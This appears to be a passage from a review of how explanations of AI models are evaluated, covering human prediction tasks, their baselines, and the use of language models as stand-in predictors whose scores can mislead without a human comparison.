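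Buçinca and colleagues argue that a prediction task forces people to study explanations they would otherwise skim. Their prediction task may also have been a weak test. Participants knew the true fat content and the system was right 75% of the time, so someone who always predicted that the system would give the correct verdict would have scored about 75%, better than participants did with the explanations. Still, a researcher who wants to know whether an explanation prevents bad decisions should measure the decisions people make.

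### Replacing the participants

Testing each new explanation method requires new participants, because people who have already learned how a model behaves are no longer beginners. Chandrasekaran and colleagues could use each worker only once, and their knowledge prediction task took about 24 minutes.

Some researchers now use another model as the predictor. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains an agent model to imitate the original model and measures how much the explanations improve the imitation. *WeNLEX* (2026) applies the idea to chest X-rays. It asks a medical vision-language model whether a finding is present, based on the explanation alone, the explanation with the image, or the image alone. The image-only result shows how well the model does without the explanation.

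That baseline matters because, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns, a language model used this way can bypass the explanation. If it already knows the likely answer, it will predict well even when the explanation is useless to a person. It also does not necessarily respond to what would impress a human reader. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tested explanations of text-based question answering and found that rewriting them in more fluent language did not necessarily help a language model predict the answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests both people and language models before and after they see the explanations. Without such a human comparison, a high score shows only that one model can predict another.
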